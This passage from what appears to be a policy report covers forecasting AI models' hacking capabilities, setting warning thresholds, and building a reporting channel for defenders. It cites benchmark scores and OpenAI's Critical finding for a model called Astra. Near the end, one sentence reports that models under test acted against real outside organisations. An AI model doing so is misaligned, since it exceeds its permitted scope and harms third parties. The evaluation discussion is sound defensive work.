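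The measurements could also be misleading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the curve's shape is partly an artefact, and notes that OpenAI tested on only a small amount of text. That text came from OpenAI's own code, and newer models train more heavily on code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured open-weight models on code, web pages and a mixture of other text, and found that the choice of text made little difference to how loss related to ability. This is mildly reassuring about OpenAI's curve, though the result comes from other companies' models.

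### Why loss is a poor guide to hacking skill

Loss hardly changed while hacking skill rose quickly. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. The hacking time horizons measured by AISI doubled several times in that period. GPT-5.5, one of the two models that landed well above AISI's trend in April 2026, had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025. Someone with the whole loss curve would have had no reason to expect GPT-5.5's hacking results.

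*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in December. It notes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning.

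Ivanov estimated the size of this effect across 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among models with the same loss, those released a year later scored 6.9 points higher. The best open-weight models were gaining 13.3 points a year, so about half of that pace would have continued even if loss had stopped falling.

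Kimi K3.1 Pro is the clearest case for hacking. It scored far higher on hacking than Kimi K3 although the two share a base model, so pretraining can't account for the difference.

Loss can also mislead without reinforcement learning, because it is an average. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. Suppose one model gives the right token a probability of 99% at nine points out of ten, but at the tenth gives it 40% and prefers a wrong token. Another model gives the right token 50% every time and never ranks another token higher. The first model has the lower loss (0.10 versus 0.69) but makes one mistake, while the second makes none. An exploit can depend on a few such decisions in thousands of lines of code.

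A sudden fall in loss is therefore a good reason to test a model's hacking skill early, though a flat loss curve doesn't justify skipping the tests.

### Predicting a hacking score from other scores

Scores on ordinary tests are closer than loss to the skill being forecast. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the results of 77 open models on eight common tests of knowledge, reasoning, programming and similar skills. They then looked for the few dimensions along which the models differed most. A single number for each model accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and three accounted for about 97%. The first number is close to general ability, and the other two put more weight on reasoning and programming.

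These three numbers make up the vector *S*ₘ for a model *m*. Ruan and colleagues connect it to training on one side and to a harder task on the other:

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f, \qquad Y_m \approx \sigma(\beta^{\top} S_m + \alpha)$$

*C*ₘ is the computation used in training, and *θ* and *ν* describe how efficiently the model's family *f* turns computation into ability. *Y*ₘ is the predicted score on the harder task, from 0 to 1. *σ* is an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ), and *β* and *α* set its slope and position. If the model has already taken the ordinary tests, a forecaster can use the second formula alone, without knowing *C*ₘ.

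Suppose ability is a single number and a model's score is a logistic function of it, with slope *β* = 2 and intercept *α* = −6. Models with abilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4 would then score about 2%, 12%, 50% and 88%. The scores jump even though ability rises evenly, and a forecaster who knew the curve would expect the jump. But the forecast is sensitive to the slope. With a slope of 1.5 and the same score for the first model, the fourth would score only 62%.

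The method did well in early tests. Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to the 47 weaker models and used them to predict the scores of the 30 stronger ones, including on tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. They could often predict where scores would start to rise sharply, using models that did only slightly better than guessing. In a separate test on agent tasks, which require many actions in a row, weaker models' results predicted GPT-4's. Programming ability had a large weight in that prediction, which is encouraging for forecasting hacking ability. They also published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions held up. This is the best evidence for the method, because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to fit models that did not yet exist.

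Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, point out that Ruan and colleagues' method requires results from a new model family before it can predict that family's other scores. To forecast further ahead, they predicted general ability from a model's release date, and the score from general ability. Of the six methods they tested on past data, this one had the smallest typical error for frontier models, about 8 percentage points. The same method had an error of 10.5 points when it used training computation instead of the date.

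Neither version works when every earlier model has scored zero. In ExploitBench's standard setup, only Mythos Preview fully exploited any of the 41 flaws. Forecasters looking at the other models' zeros could not have told whether the first full exploit would come the next month or five years later. They could instead fit a curve to partial scores, which would work provided that partial success leads to full success at a steady rate.

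### Fine-tuning a weaker model

Another approach is to fine-tune a weaker model, which means training it further on examples of the task, and see how many examples it needs to succeed. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that a fine-tuned model starts to succeed at an earlier stage of pretraining than an untuned one, and that using more examples makes this point earlier still. By measuring how the point moved as they reduced the number of examples, they could estimate where it would be with almost none.

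Their main experiment used the open OpenLLaMA models, which have 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. On four language tests, the smallest model's checkpoints were at or close to guessing when given only a few examples in the prompt, while the two larger models eventually did better. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned the small model's checkpoints on different amounts of data and fitted two formulas:

$$\text{Score} = A\,\max(E(D) - L,\ 0) + B, \qquad E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{a} + C$$

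*L* is a checkpoint's pretraining loss, *D* is the number of fine-tuning examples, and *E*(*D*) is the loss at which the score starts to rise above its floor, *B*. *A*, *k*, *a* and *C* are constants. Setting *D* to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt gives a prediction for models that haven't been fine-tuned. The researchers compared this prediction with the results of the two larger models.

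All four predictions came within 0.1 of the true loss. Snell and colleagues then left out the later checkpoints to find how early the method still worked. The last column below converts their results into months, using an estimate that the computation in large training runs doubles about every nine months, as quoted by Pimpale and colleagues.

| Test | How much more computation the first successful model needed | Months of growth in training runs |
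|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects) | 4.3 times | 19 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times | 18 |
| CoLA (grammar) | 2.3 times | 11 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times | 8 |

The actual warning would be shorter, since data and methods improve along with computation. A margin of 0.1 is also wide today. OpenAI's loss fell by only 0.15 between GPT-4 and the model that produced the mathematical results. This comparison is rough because the two sets of losses come from different texts, but an error of 0.1 could now equal most of the progress a forecaster wants to predict.

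Snell and colleagues also tried a task closer to hacking, a set of difficult programming problems called APPS. The three Llama 2 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, each solved less than 0.2% of them. They forecast that a Llama 2 model would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. No Llama 2 model that large existed, so they could not check the forecast.

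Ivanov's results undermine Snell and colleagues' assumption that models with the same pretraining loss are equally capable. The assumption was reasonable for models trained in nearly the same way. But if newer models can do more at the same loss, an ability will tend to appear before models reach the loss at which it was forecast. Snell and colleagues had warned that their predictions might not carry over to models trained differently.

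They also doubted that fine-tuning would work as well for agents that must combine many skills. If so, the method would be less suitable for predicting whole intrusions than for predicting a narrow skill, such as turning a known flaw into an exploit. Z.ai's experience with GLM-5.3 suggests that extra training does improve that narrow skill. The experiment also produces a model that is better at attacking computers, so the developer has to guard it as carefully as the finished product.

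### Testing checkpoints during training

Testing a checkpoint on real hacking tasks gives less notice than the other methods but needs the fewest assumptions. The tester measures the skill itself and assumes that later versions of the model will have at least as much of it. For Mythos Preview, results from the first version that Anthropic's staff used could have given defenders up to six weeks' notice before the announcement. But those results would have understated the skill of the April version, which was much stronger.

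The tests have to continue after pretraining. A pretraining checkpoint hasn't been trained to use tools or follow instructions, so the developer must give it some of that training before it can attempt an intrusion, and this may not match the training the finished model gets. A large rise in capability can also come entirely after pretraining, as it did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. A developer that tested only at the end of pretraining would have missed that rise.

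A model's test score depends heavily on how hard testers try to draw out its abilities. Pimpale and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed about 33% of the real software bugs in SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold and 62% with the best public scaffold. They forecast that the best model in January 2026 would score 54% with a simple scaffold, so a better scaffold had already taken an existing model past that score by early 2025. If the same gap held in a hacking test, a developer using basic tools could be a year behind a skilled attacker. A checkpoint test with strong elicitation can serve as a forecast, because it shows what the next model may do without special help.

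Earlier methods can't replace these tests. If frontier models behave like the small ones in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, what a model learns in a particular training run depends partly on chance, and no one can predict it with certainty from compute, loss or the results of weaker models.

### How forecasts of hacking scores turned out

A forecast can be scored only if it gives a measure, a level and a date. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues made such a forecast for Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles taken from competitions. They first fitted a line to models' ratings over time on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to predict Cybench scores from those ratings. For January 2026, they predicted a score of 55% with a simple scaffold and 66% with the best ones. They expected a score of 90% around December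 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029.

Models improved faster than forecast. Anthropic runs 35 of the 40 puzzles, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, solved 89% of those on a single attempt. Even if it had failed the other five, it would have solved 78% of the full set. The forecast's curve reached 78% in about May 2026 and 89% in about November 2026, so the model was between six months and a year early.

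In February 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 96% of the 35 puzzles on a single attempt. Opus 4.6 scored about 100% with up to 30 attempts at each puzzle, according to aiworld.eu, which also reports that Anthropic declared the test no longer useful for tracking progress. The five missing puzzles leave some doubt about the exact date, but models probably passed 90% before the forecast's interval began.

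Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecast might be too cautious because it left out recent gains from letting models reason for longer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) later found such gains in other data. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and compared how well each predicted later models. For three of the measures, two separate lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Ability jumped once when reasoning models arrived and then rose two to three times as fast, so a line drawn through earlier models would have been too low. Those three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, as it often can in hacking. The fourth measure, which allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

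Other forecasters also underestimated progress. AISI's November 2025 estimate that hacking time horizons doubled every 8 months lasted only until February 2026. That spring, Ajeya Cotra of METR, a well-known forecaster of AI progress, titled an essay *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The early end of a published forecast range has been a better guide for planning than the middle.

Even a perfect forecast of Cybench scores would not have given warning of the jump in April, because Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both scored about 100% on Anthropic's version despite the huge gap between them in exploiting the Firefox flaws. A forecaster needed to pick the right skill as well as the right date, which is harder. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. OpenAI's expectation of "transformative capabilities"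 at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 has the same weakness, because the phrase could mean almost anything. A forecast of the ExploitBench score at that loss would be much more useful to defenders, and people could check it later.

### Lead time, cost and access to the data

| Method | Earliest useful result | Main cost | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned computation | Before training starts | Almost none | The developer; others can only estimate |
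| Pretraining loss | Before training, from small runs, and then throughout | Small runs | The developer, unless it publishes |
| Scores on other tests | When a checkpoint can take ordinary tests | Testing 10 to 20 models | Anyone, for released models |
| Fine-tuning | When models have a half to a quarter of the computation needed | Many fine-tuning runs | The developer; anyone, for open-weight models |
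| Checkpoint tests | Weeks or months before release | Expert testers and long test runs | The developer and testers it admits |
| Forecasts by date | A year or more ahead | Some analysis | Anyone |

Outsiders can forecast the general pace of progress in AI hacking from public models, but they can't tell whether a particular unreleased model will be ahead of that pace, because doing so requires the planned computation, the current loss or a checkpoint, which the developer has. A government that relies on public data will therefore tend to learn of a jump when the model comes out.

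OpenAI has made a small exception by including an internal model in its published losses. Mowshowitz notes a further gap between that model and GPT-6.2, so outsiders know that a model with a lower loss exists before they can use it. They could find out how well it hacks only if OpenAI tested it and shared the results, or gave CAISI or AISI a copy.

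## Setting the threshold for a warning

Hacking scores rise with almost every new model, so a developer can't raise an alarm each time. It needs to choose in advance a capability threshold at which it must act. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum has published one for hacking, but these thresholds mainly determine when a company must strengthen its own safeguards. A threshold for warning others should be lower, because defenders need longer to patch their systems than a company needs to restrict its product.

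### The thresholds companies use

A threshold can be based on the computing power used in training, the model's abilities, the harm it could help cause, or the overall risk. The Frontier Model Forum notes that computing power is the easiest to measure but doesn't always correspond to danger, while overall risk matters most but is very hard to estimate. Most companies use abilities as a compromise. The forum listed its members' cyber thresholds in February 2026, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes that company's two levels in more detail.

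| Company | Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cyber Operations | "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", for example by finding new chains of zero-day exploits, writing complex malware or running large intrusions that are hard to detect |
| Google DeepMind | Cyber uplift level 1 | give "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
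| OpenAI | High | remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" |
| OpenAI | Critical | without human help, find and build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone |

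Uplift is the help a model gives beyond what people could get elsewhere, and a hardened target is one whose owner has set it up to resist attack. The forum's table leaves the company name off one row, but the row's place in the alphabetical list suggests it is Google's. Google DeepMind revised its framework in April 2026, so the wording may have changed.

Words like "significantly" and "sufficient" leave a lot to the developer's judgement, as the forum acknowledges. Meta's first level is easier to check because it requires automated takeover of a company-sized network that is fully patched and uses multi-factor login. Two testers would probably agree on whether a model had done this, even if they disagreed about whether it "significantly" enhances attacks. The forum also points out that most thresholds concern low-skilled attackers and barely cover state hacking groups, which could do the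 most harm.

Some frameworks have an earlier alert level. OpenAI's High level gives early warning of Critical, since a High model needs safeguards before release and a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI first treated a model as High for hacking in February 2026, about six months before it suspected that another had reached Critical. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework used alert thresholds to flag models for assessment, and version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new levels but criticises the company for still relying on its own judgement. The forum lists only one level for Anthropic.

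### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

OpenAI starts with automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability level. If the results are unclear, the company can order a "deep dive", such as testing by experts or outside evaluators. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject.

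GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach Critical. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that level, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. This conclusion required less evidence than a firm finding, so announcing it served as an alert. OpenAI tightened security, paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new rules, and said it would work with government agencies to test the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported the firm finding 25 days after the announcement, and the company released the model two days later.

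Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the model's recall of published flaws may have inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. On this test, Astra still took control of programs far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

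OpenAI's experts also gave Astra a goal and some standard tools, and supervised without offering any ideas. After 29 hours, it had a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user account.

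The security company Irregular got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 FrontierCyber challenges, which use real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Most of the medium and hard challenges also remained unsolved, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

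OpenAI's definition of Critical requires exploits in "many" hardened systems but doesn't say how many, and one browser and one operating system are not obviously enough. OpenAI took the cautious view, but another company with the same results could have argued that its model was still below the threshold. A definition that named ten types of system and required success against three would have been harder to dispute.

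### Measuring the cost of the hardest stages

A threshold could also depend on how much a model reduces the cost of an attack. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), argues that AI's main danger in hacking is a sudden fall in the cost of stages that used to be slow, expensive or impossible for most attackers. The paper calls these stages bottlenecks, and its definition of cost includes time, labour, specialist knowledge and the difficulty of repeating an attack at scale.

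If stage *i* of an attack normally costs *c*ᵢ and a model reduces that to a fraction *r*ᵢ, the whole attack costs

$$C = \sum_i r_i c_i$$

Suppose an attack takes 10 days of reconnaissance, 60 days to develop an exploit, 10 days to move through the network and 20 days of work to stay hidden. A model that cuts reconnaissance to zero days saves 10% of the total time. A model that only cuts exploit development, to 6 days, saves 54%. Staying hidden then becomes the bottleneck, at 20 of the remaining 46 days, so the next test should concentrate on it.

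Astra's results suggest a similar shift. On Irregular's shorter challenges, it averaged a 100% success rate both at finding and exploiting flaws and at simulated network attacks, but 52% at evading detection. Rodriguez and colleagues had found that existing tests often neglected evasion and keeping a foothold in a network.

One proposal is to track the cost of a representative "basket" of attacks, much as economists track inflation. The basket contains seven typical attack chains, chosen using data on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. A government could then ask for a warning when a model halves the cost of the basket for a moderately skilled attacker. It should repeat the calculation for other attackers, because a percentage saving doesn't capture the change for someone who previously couldn't complete a stage at any price.

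The approach connects a test result to what attackers can afford, which a benchmark score alone does not. But much of the cost data would have to come from expert judgement, and a basket based on past attacks could miss new ones. The researchers intend it to be updated regularly.

### Test intervals and safety margins

A model can improve a lot between tests. If its time horizon doubles every *D* months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(Δ/*D*) between tests Δ months apart. The table uses AISI's older and newer doubling times, and the doubling time of about 2.9 months implied by its tests with larger token budgets.

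| Time between tests | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4.7 months | Every 2.9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.6-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 6 months | 1.7-fold | 2.4-fold | 4.2-fold |

A model might be just below the alert level at one test and pass it the next day, in which case nobody would know until the next test. People then need time to respond. If they need *R* months to prepare before models reach the main threshold *T*, the alert level *A* should be no higher than

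$$A = T \cdot 2^{-(\Delta + R)/D}$$

Suppose the main threshold is a time horizon of 10 hours, preparation takes two months, and the horizon doubles every 4.7 months. With tests every three months, the alert level should be about 4.8 hours. With monthly tests it could be 6.4 hours, but with tests every six months it would have to be 3.1 hours. Testing more often therefore lets a developer wait longer before raising an alert, without reducing the time to prepare.

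The margin works only if every test draws out the model's abilities equally well. In AISI's tests, a larger token budget raised one model's horizon about sixfold, which is more than any of the margins above. If a developer tests with a small token budget, its model could therefore cross the main threshold without triggering an alert.

A margin designed for steady growth can also be too small for an abrupt gain. A model with a horizon of 4.7 hours would be just below the 4.8-hour alert level. After three months of steady growth, its successor would reach 7.3 hours and trigger the alert while still below the 10-hour threshold. But if the successor were also eight months ahead of the trend, as Mythos Preview may have been, it would reach almost 24 hours, and the first alert would come when the model was already far above the threshold.

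To allow for a jump of that size, the alert level would have to be about 1.5 hours. If growth stayed steady, that alert would sound 13 months before models reached the main threshold, and people would probably start ignoring it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) supports safety margins because dangerous abilities may arise unexpectedly, but a margin large enough for every possible jump would make the alert almost permanent.

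A better answer is to test checkpoints at set points in training as well as at regular time intervals. The developer would then discover a jump in capability while it still controlled the only copies of the model, though testing would not prevent the jump. OpenAI's framework allows the company to assess an unfinished checkpoint if forecasts suggest that it could pose a severe risk during development.

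### False alarms and missed models

Tests make mistakes in both directions, and reducing one kind usually increases the other. Here is an illustrative example; the numbers are not estimates. Suppose developers release 12 models a year and each has a 10% chance of crossing the threshold. The tests detect 90% of the models that cross it and wrongly flag 15% of the others. In an average year, the result is

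$$\text{true alarms} = 12 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 \approx 1.1$$
$$\text{false alarms} = 12 \times 0.9 \times 0.15 \approx 1.6$$
$$\text{misses} = 12 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \approx 0.1$$

Most models don't cross the threshold, so only 40% of the alarms are true, even though the tests are fairly accurate. The table shows the results for other numbers.

| Case | True alarms a year | False alarms a year | Misses a year | Share of alarms that are true |
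|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.12 | 40% |
| Stricter test: 70% detection, 5% false alarms | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 61% |
| More sensitive test: 98% detection, 30% false alarms | 1.2 | 3.2 | 0.02 | 27% |
| 2% of models cross | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.02 | 11% |
| 30% of models cross | 3.2 | 1.3 | 0.36 | 72% |

The original test misses a dangerous model about once every eight years, and the stricter test about once every three. Which test is best depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Switching from the original test to the more sensitive one adds about 1.6 false alarms and prevents about 0.1 misses each year, so it is worthwhile if a miss is at least 17 times as bad as a false alarm. The stricter test is better than the original only if a miss is less than 4.5 times as bad.

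A false alarm does little harm if it leads only to a confidential call to CAISI and some further tests. It does much more if it delays a release for weeks and sends thousands of organisations rushing to patch their systems, and after two or three such alarms, people may ignore the next one. Failing to warn could leave defenders unprepared for a model that attackers can already use. OpenAI's framework is meant for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even a small chance of such harm would justify many extra tests.

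This favours two stages, with a sensitive test first and a more careful one before anyone issues a wide warning. Suppose the first stage is the more sensitive test in the table, and the second confirms 95% of the true alarms and 20% of the false ones. Together they would give about 1.1 true alarms, 0.6 false alarms and 0.08 misses a year, with fewer false alarms and misses than the original test. This requires between four and five careful investigations a year. OpenAI's automated tests and deep dives work in much the same way. But the calculation assumes that the two stages' errors are independent, and they may both miss the same model if they use the same poor scaffold.

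The example also treats each release as independent of earlier ones. In practice, once one of a company's models crosses a threshold, its later flagship models usually will too. Further alarms at that threshold then add little information, so the company needs a higher one. A government still benefits from knowing when a second or third company crosses the original threshold, because the capability could then leak from one more place.

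### Choosing what kind of threshold to use

A public threshold lets outsiders see whether a company has moved it, and lets defenders plan for it. But a company can avoid the resulting duties by aiming just below the threshold, for instance by ending its tests early. Public test questions also tend to end up in training data, as may have happened with ExploitBench. A secret threshold is harder to game and keeps attackers from learning which abilities worry a government most, but developers can't prepare for it and outsiders can't check whether officials apply it fairly. The US government chose a classified threshold in Executive Order 14409. In principle, the best compromise is probably to publish the required level of ability but keep the test questions secret and replace them often.

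A fixed threshold shows how dangerous a model is, while a threshold based on the rate of change shows that progress is faster than expected. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI's scores on capture-the-flag puzzles rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. The later model was still below OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity risk, but a rise of 49 points in three months was a good reason to prepare, and OpenAI began planning as if each new model could reach that level. It first treated a model as High about three months later.

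A trigger based on the rate of progress also has weaknesses. Slow progress can take a model to a dangerous level without setting it off, a weak model can set it off by improving from a low base, and random variation can look like a jump when there are few earlier models for comparison. It works best as a reason to test more often, with warnings to others based on a fixed capability level.

Testers also must decide whether the threshold applies to a model alone or to a model with a scaffold. Results with one plain scaffold are easier to compare, but attackers will use the best scaffold they can get. OpenAI's framework defines Critical partly in terms of a "tool-augmented model" and calls for tests with the best scaffolds available. For the browser and operating system tests, Astra ran in OpenAI's standard coding scaffold with up to 64 helper agents. Because people often dispute how much the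 scaffold contributed to a result, a developer could apply the threshold to the strongest combination of model and scaffold and publish the plain-scaffold score beside it. The developer should also retest released models when better scaffolds appear.

### Signs that a threshold is failing

A company deserves suspicion if it rewrites a threshold just as its models approach it. In 2025, a forum post titled *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High cyber threshold "pretty vague" and said Critical sounded "extremely high". Astra reached Critical less than 17 months after OpenAI published that wording. To its credit, OpenAI didn't raise the threshold to avoid the finding.

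The rules for what happens next were less settled. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical, and that it would halt further development at that level until it had specified suitable safeguards. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was still rewriting the document on 18 August, after the alert about Astra. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, but smaller-scale training continued. On 28 September, after Astra's release, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said a framework to codify the new training practices was still in preparation.

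Stelling and colleagues reviewed 12 companies' frameworks and found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. If a company doesn't publish a log of its changes, outsiders have trouble telling a reasonable correction from a retreat. They also warn that companies that measure risk relative to their competitors could lower their standards together. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, though it must say so publicly and remain more protective than the rival.

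Models can also reach a test's maximum score before they reach the threshold it is meant to detect. OpenAI retired its internal capture-the-flag test and the CVE-Bench benchmark because newer models had saturated them. Astra has now reached the top of ExploitBench too, even at the lowest reasoning setting tested. Developers need a harder replacement before models saturate the old test. Models have not yet saturated FrontierCyber or OpenAI's new Sandbox Bench, where Astra broke through 10 of 22 targets and Sol only one.

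The most persistent problem is that developers assess their own models. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the 12 companies no credit for involving internal auditors, and found that most had no senior executive dedicated to risk. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assesses severe risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. In either case, OpenAI still decides whether its own models have crossed the threshold.

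OpenAI's decision on Astra was stricter than Irregular's results alone would have required. But outsiders hear much more about a model that a company declares dangerous than about one it judges to be just below the threshold. Outside testers are most useful for these borderline models, because the company has the most to gain from a favourable judgement and the public has the least evidence to check it.

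## Designing the reporting channel

When a model reaches an alert level, its developer may be the only organisation that knows. This helps defenders only if the developer has somewhere to report it and the recipient knows how to respond. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, which draws on interviews with 66 experts, is the most detailed plan for such a channel. It covers hacking, biological and other dangers from "dual-use" capabilities, meaning those useful for both harm and protection.

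### Finders, a coordinator and defenders

The plan divides the work among finders, a coordinator and defenders. Finders discover what a model can do. They include the developer's own testers, contractors such as METR, government testers and independent researchers. The coordinator collects their reports, judges how urgent they are and passes them to defenders, who act on them. For hacking, the lead defender would be the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, not to be confused with CAISI, which tests models), working with offices in the Energy and Treasury departments.

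With a single coordinator, a finder knows whom to tell, and a developer deals with one office instead of a dozen. Under the plan, the office would need an estimated 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. Most would come from the five to ten companies with the most advanced models. If each company reported on hacking every quarter, they would file 20 to 40 hacking reports a year, few enough for experts to read properly.

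The plan found no obvious home for the office in the US government and listed four candidates.

| Possible home | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Industry and Security | Took in reports under Executive Order 14110 | Enforces export controls, so companies would be reporting to a regulator |
| CAISI (then the US AI Safety Institute) | Knows how to test models and is not a regulator | Can't compel a company to report |
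| CISA | Already shares threat information with companies and other agencies | Has lost staff and funding |
| Energy Department's technology office | Has access to classified test facilities | Much smaller than the others |

*An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024), a shorter memo based on the same research, proposes that the Bureau of Industry and Security receive the reports. CAISI looks like a better choice now than it did in 2024, because companies already send it unreleased models under voluntary agreements. Congress could make reporting a legal duty and leave CAISI to receive the reports.

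### Why vulnerability disclosure is only a partial model

The plan is loosely based on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the usual way of handling software flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately. The maker writes a patch, and the researcher publishes the details once users can install it. The researcher may publish anyway if the maker does nothing. When a flaw affects many products, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can help the makers work together.

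Capability reports can follow the same order, with private notice first and publicity last. But there is no single patch for a capability. A developer can restrict its own model, but it can't stop other companies from building models with the same skill, and AISI found that the best open-weight models were only four to seven months behind. Defenders need thousands of ordinary patches and better-protected networks, and people who have never seen the model will do most of that work. A capability report therefore has no natural end, and the coordinator has to keep it open as other models catch up and new scaffolds draw out more ability.

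The incentives also differ. The person who finds a software flaw is often an outsider with no reason to hide it, but the first to find a dangerous capability is usually the developer, which may prefer to say nothing. An outsider can't safely put pressure on the developer by threatening to publish, because publication would tell attackers what is possible before defenders were ready. The pressure to report therefore has to come from a law or contract.

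A claim about a model's capability is also harder to check than a report of a software flaw. A maintainer can usually reproduce a flaw from a good description, but a coordinator needs access to the model, or at least to the full test records, to confirm what it can do.

### Who must report, and when

Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee would require reports from developers of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This rule is easy to apply before training starts, and it spares small companies. But better data and methods keep reducing the computing power that a given skill requires, and Kimi K3.1 Pro gained much of its hacking skill from further training on an existing base model. Their memo would let officials lower the limit, for example to 10²⁵. It would be better to use computing power only to decide which companies must test their models, and to base the duty to report on the test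 results.

An American law would also have little effect on Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai. CAISI or AISI will often be the one to discover capability gains in their models, sometimes after release.

The memo compares its first version of the system to a fire alarm, which would work best for large, sudden jumps. Several experts consulted for the longer plan worried that many small gains could add up to a crisis without triggering the alarm. People also disagree about what counts as a jump. Meserole (2026) testified for the Frontier Model Forum that the hacking skills of current models follow a long-standing trend and are not an unexpected jump. If developers had to report only surprises, a company that shared this view would have had nothing to report in April. Requiring a report when a model reaches a fixed capability level avoids this disagreement.

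The plan calls for deadlines but doesn't set one. It points to a 2022 law that gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a serious cyber incident, and to guidelines that give federal agencies one hour. The event that starts the deadline matters more than the deadline's length. After OpenAI first couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical, it took 25 days to reach a firm finding. A 72-hour deadline counted from the firm finding would have let OpenAI wait 28 days after that first doubt to give notice, instead of three. A developer could therefore send a few lines within 72 hours of the first worrying result, and a full report when it is ready.

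A report due only at public release would come too late. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, and a thief or dishonest employee could misuse a model during such a period. In 2026, models under test at OpenAI and AISI acted against real outside organisations, so a model can cause trouble without being released. A draft bill from Senator Warner's office (2026) would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board and provide for testing before public release. The testing would be more useful if it, and any report of the results, came before wide internal use.

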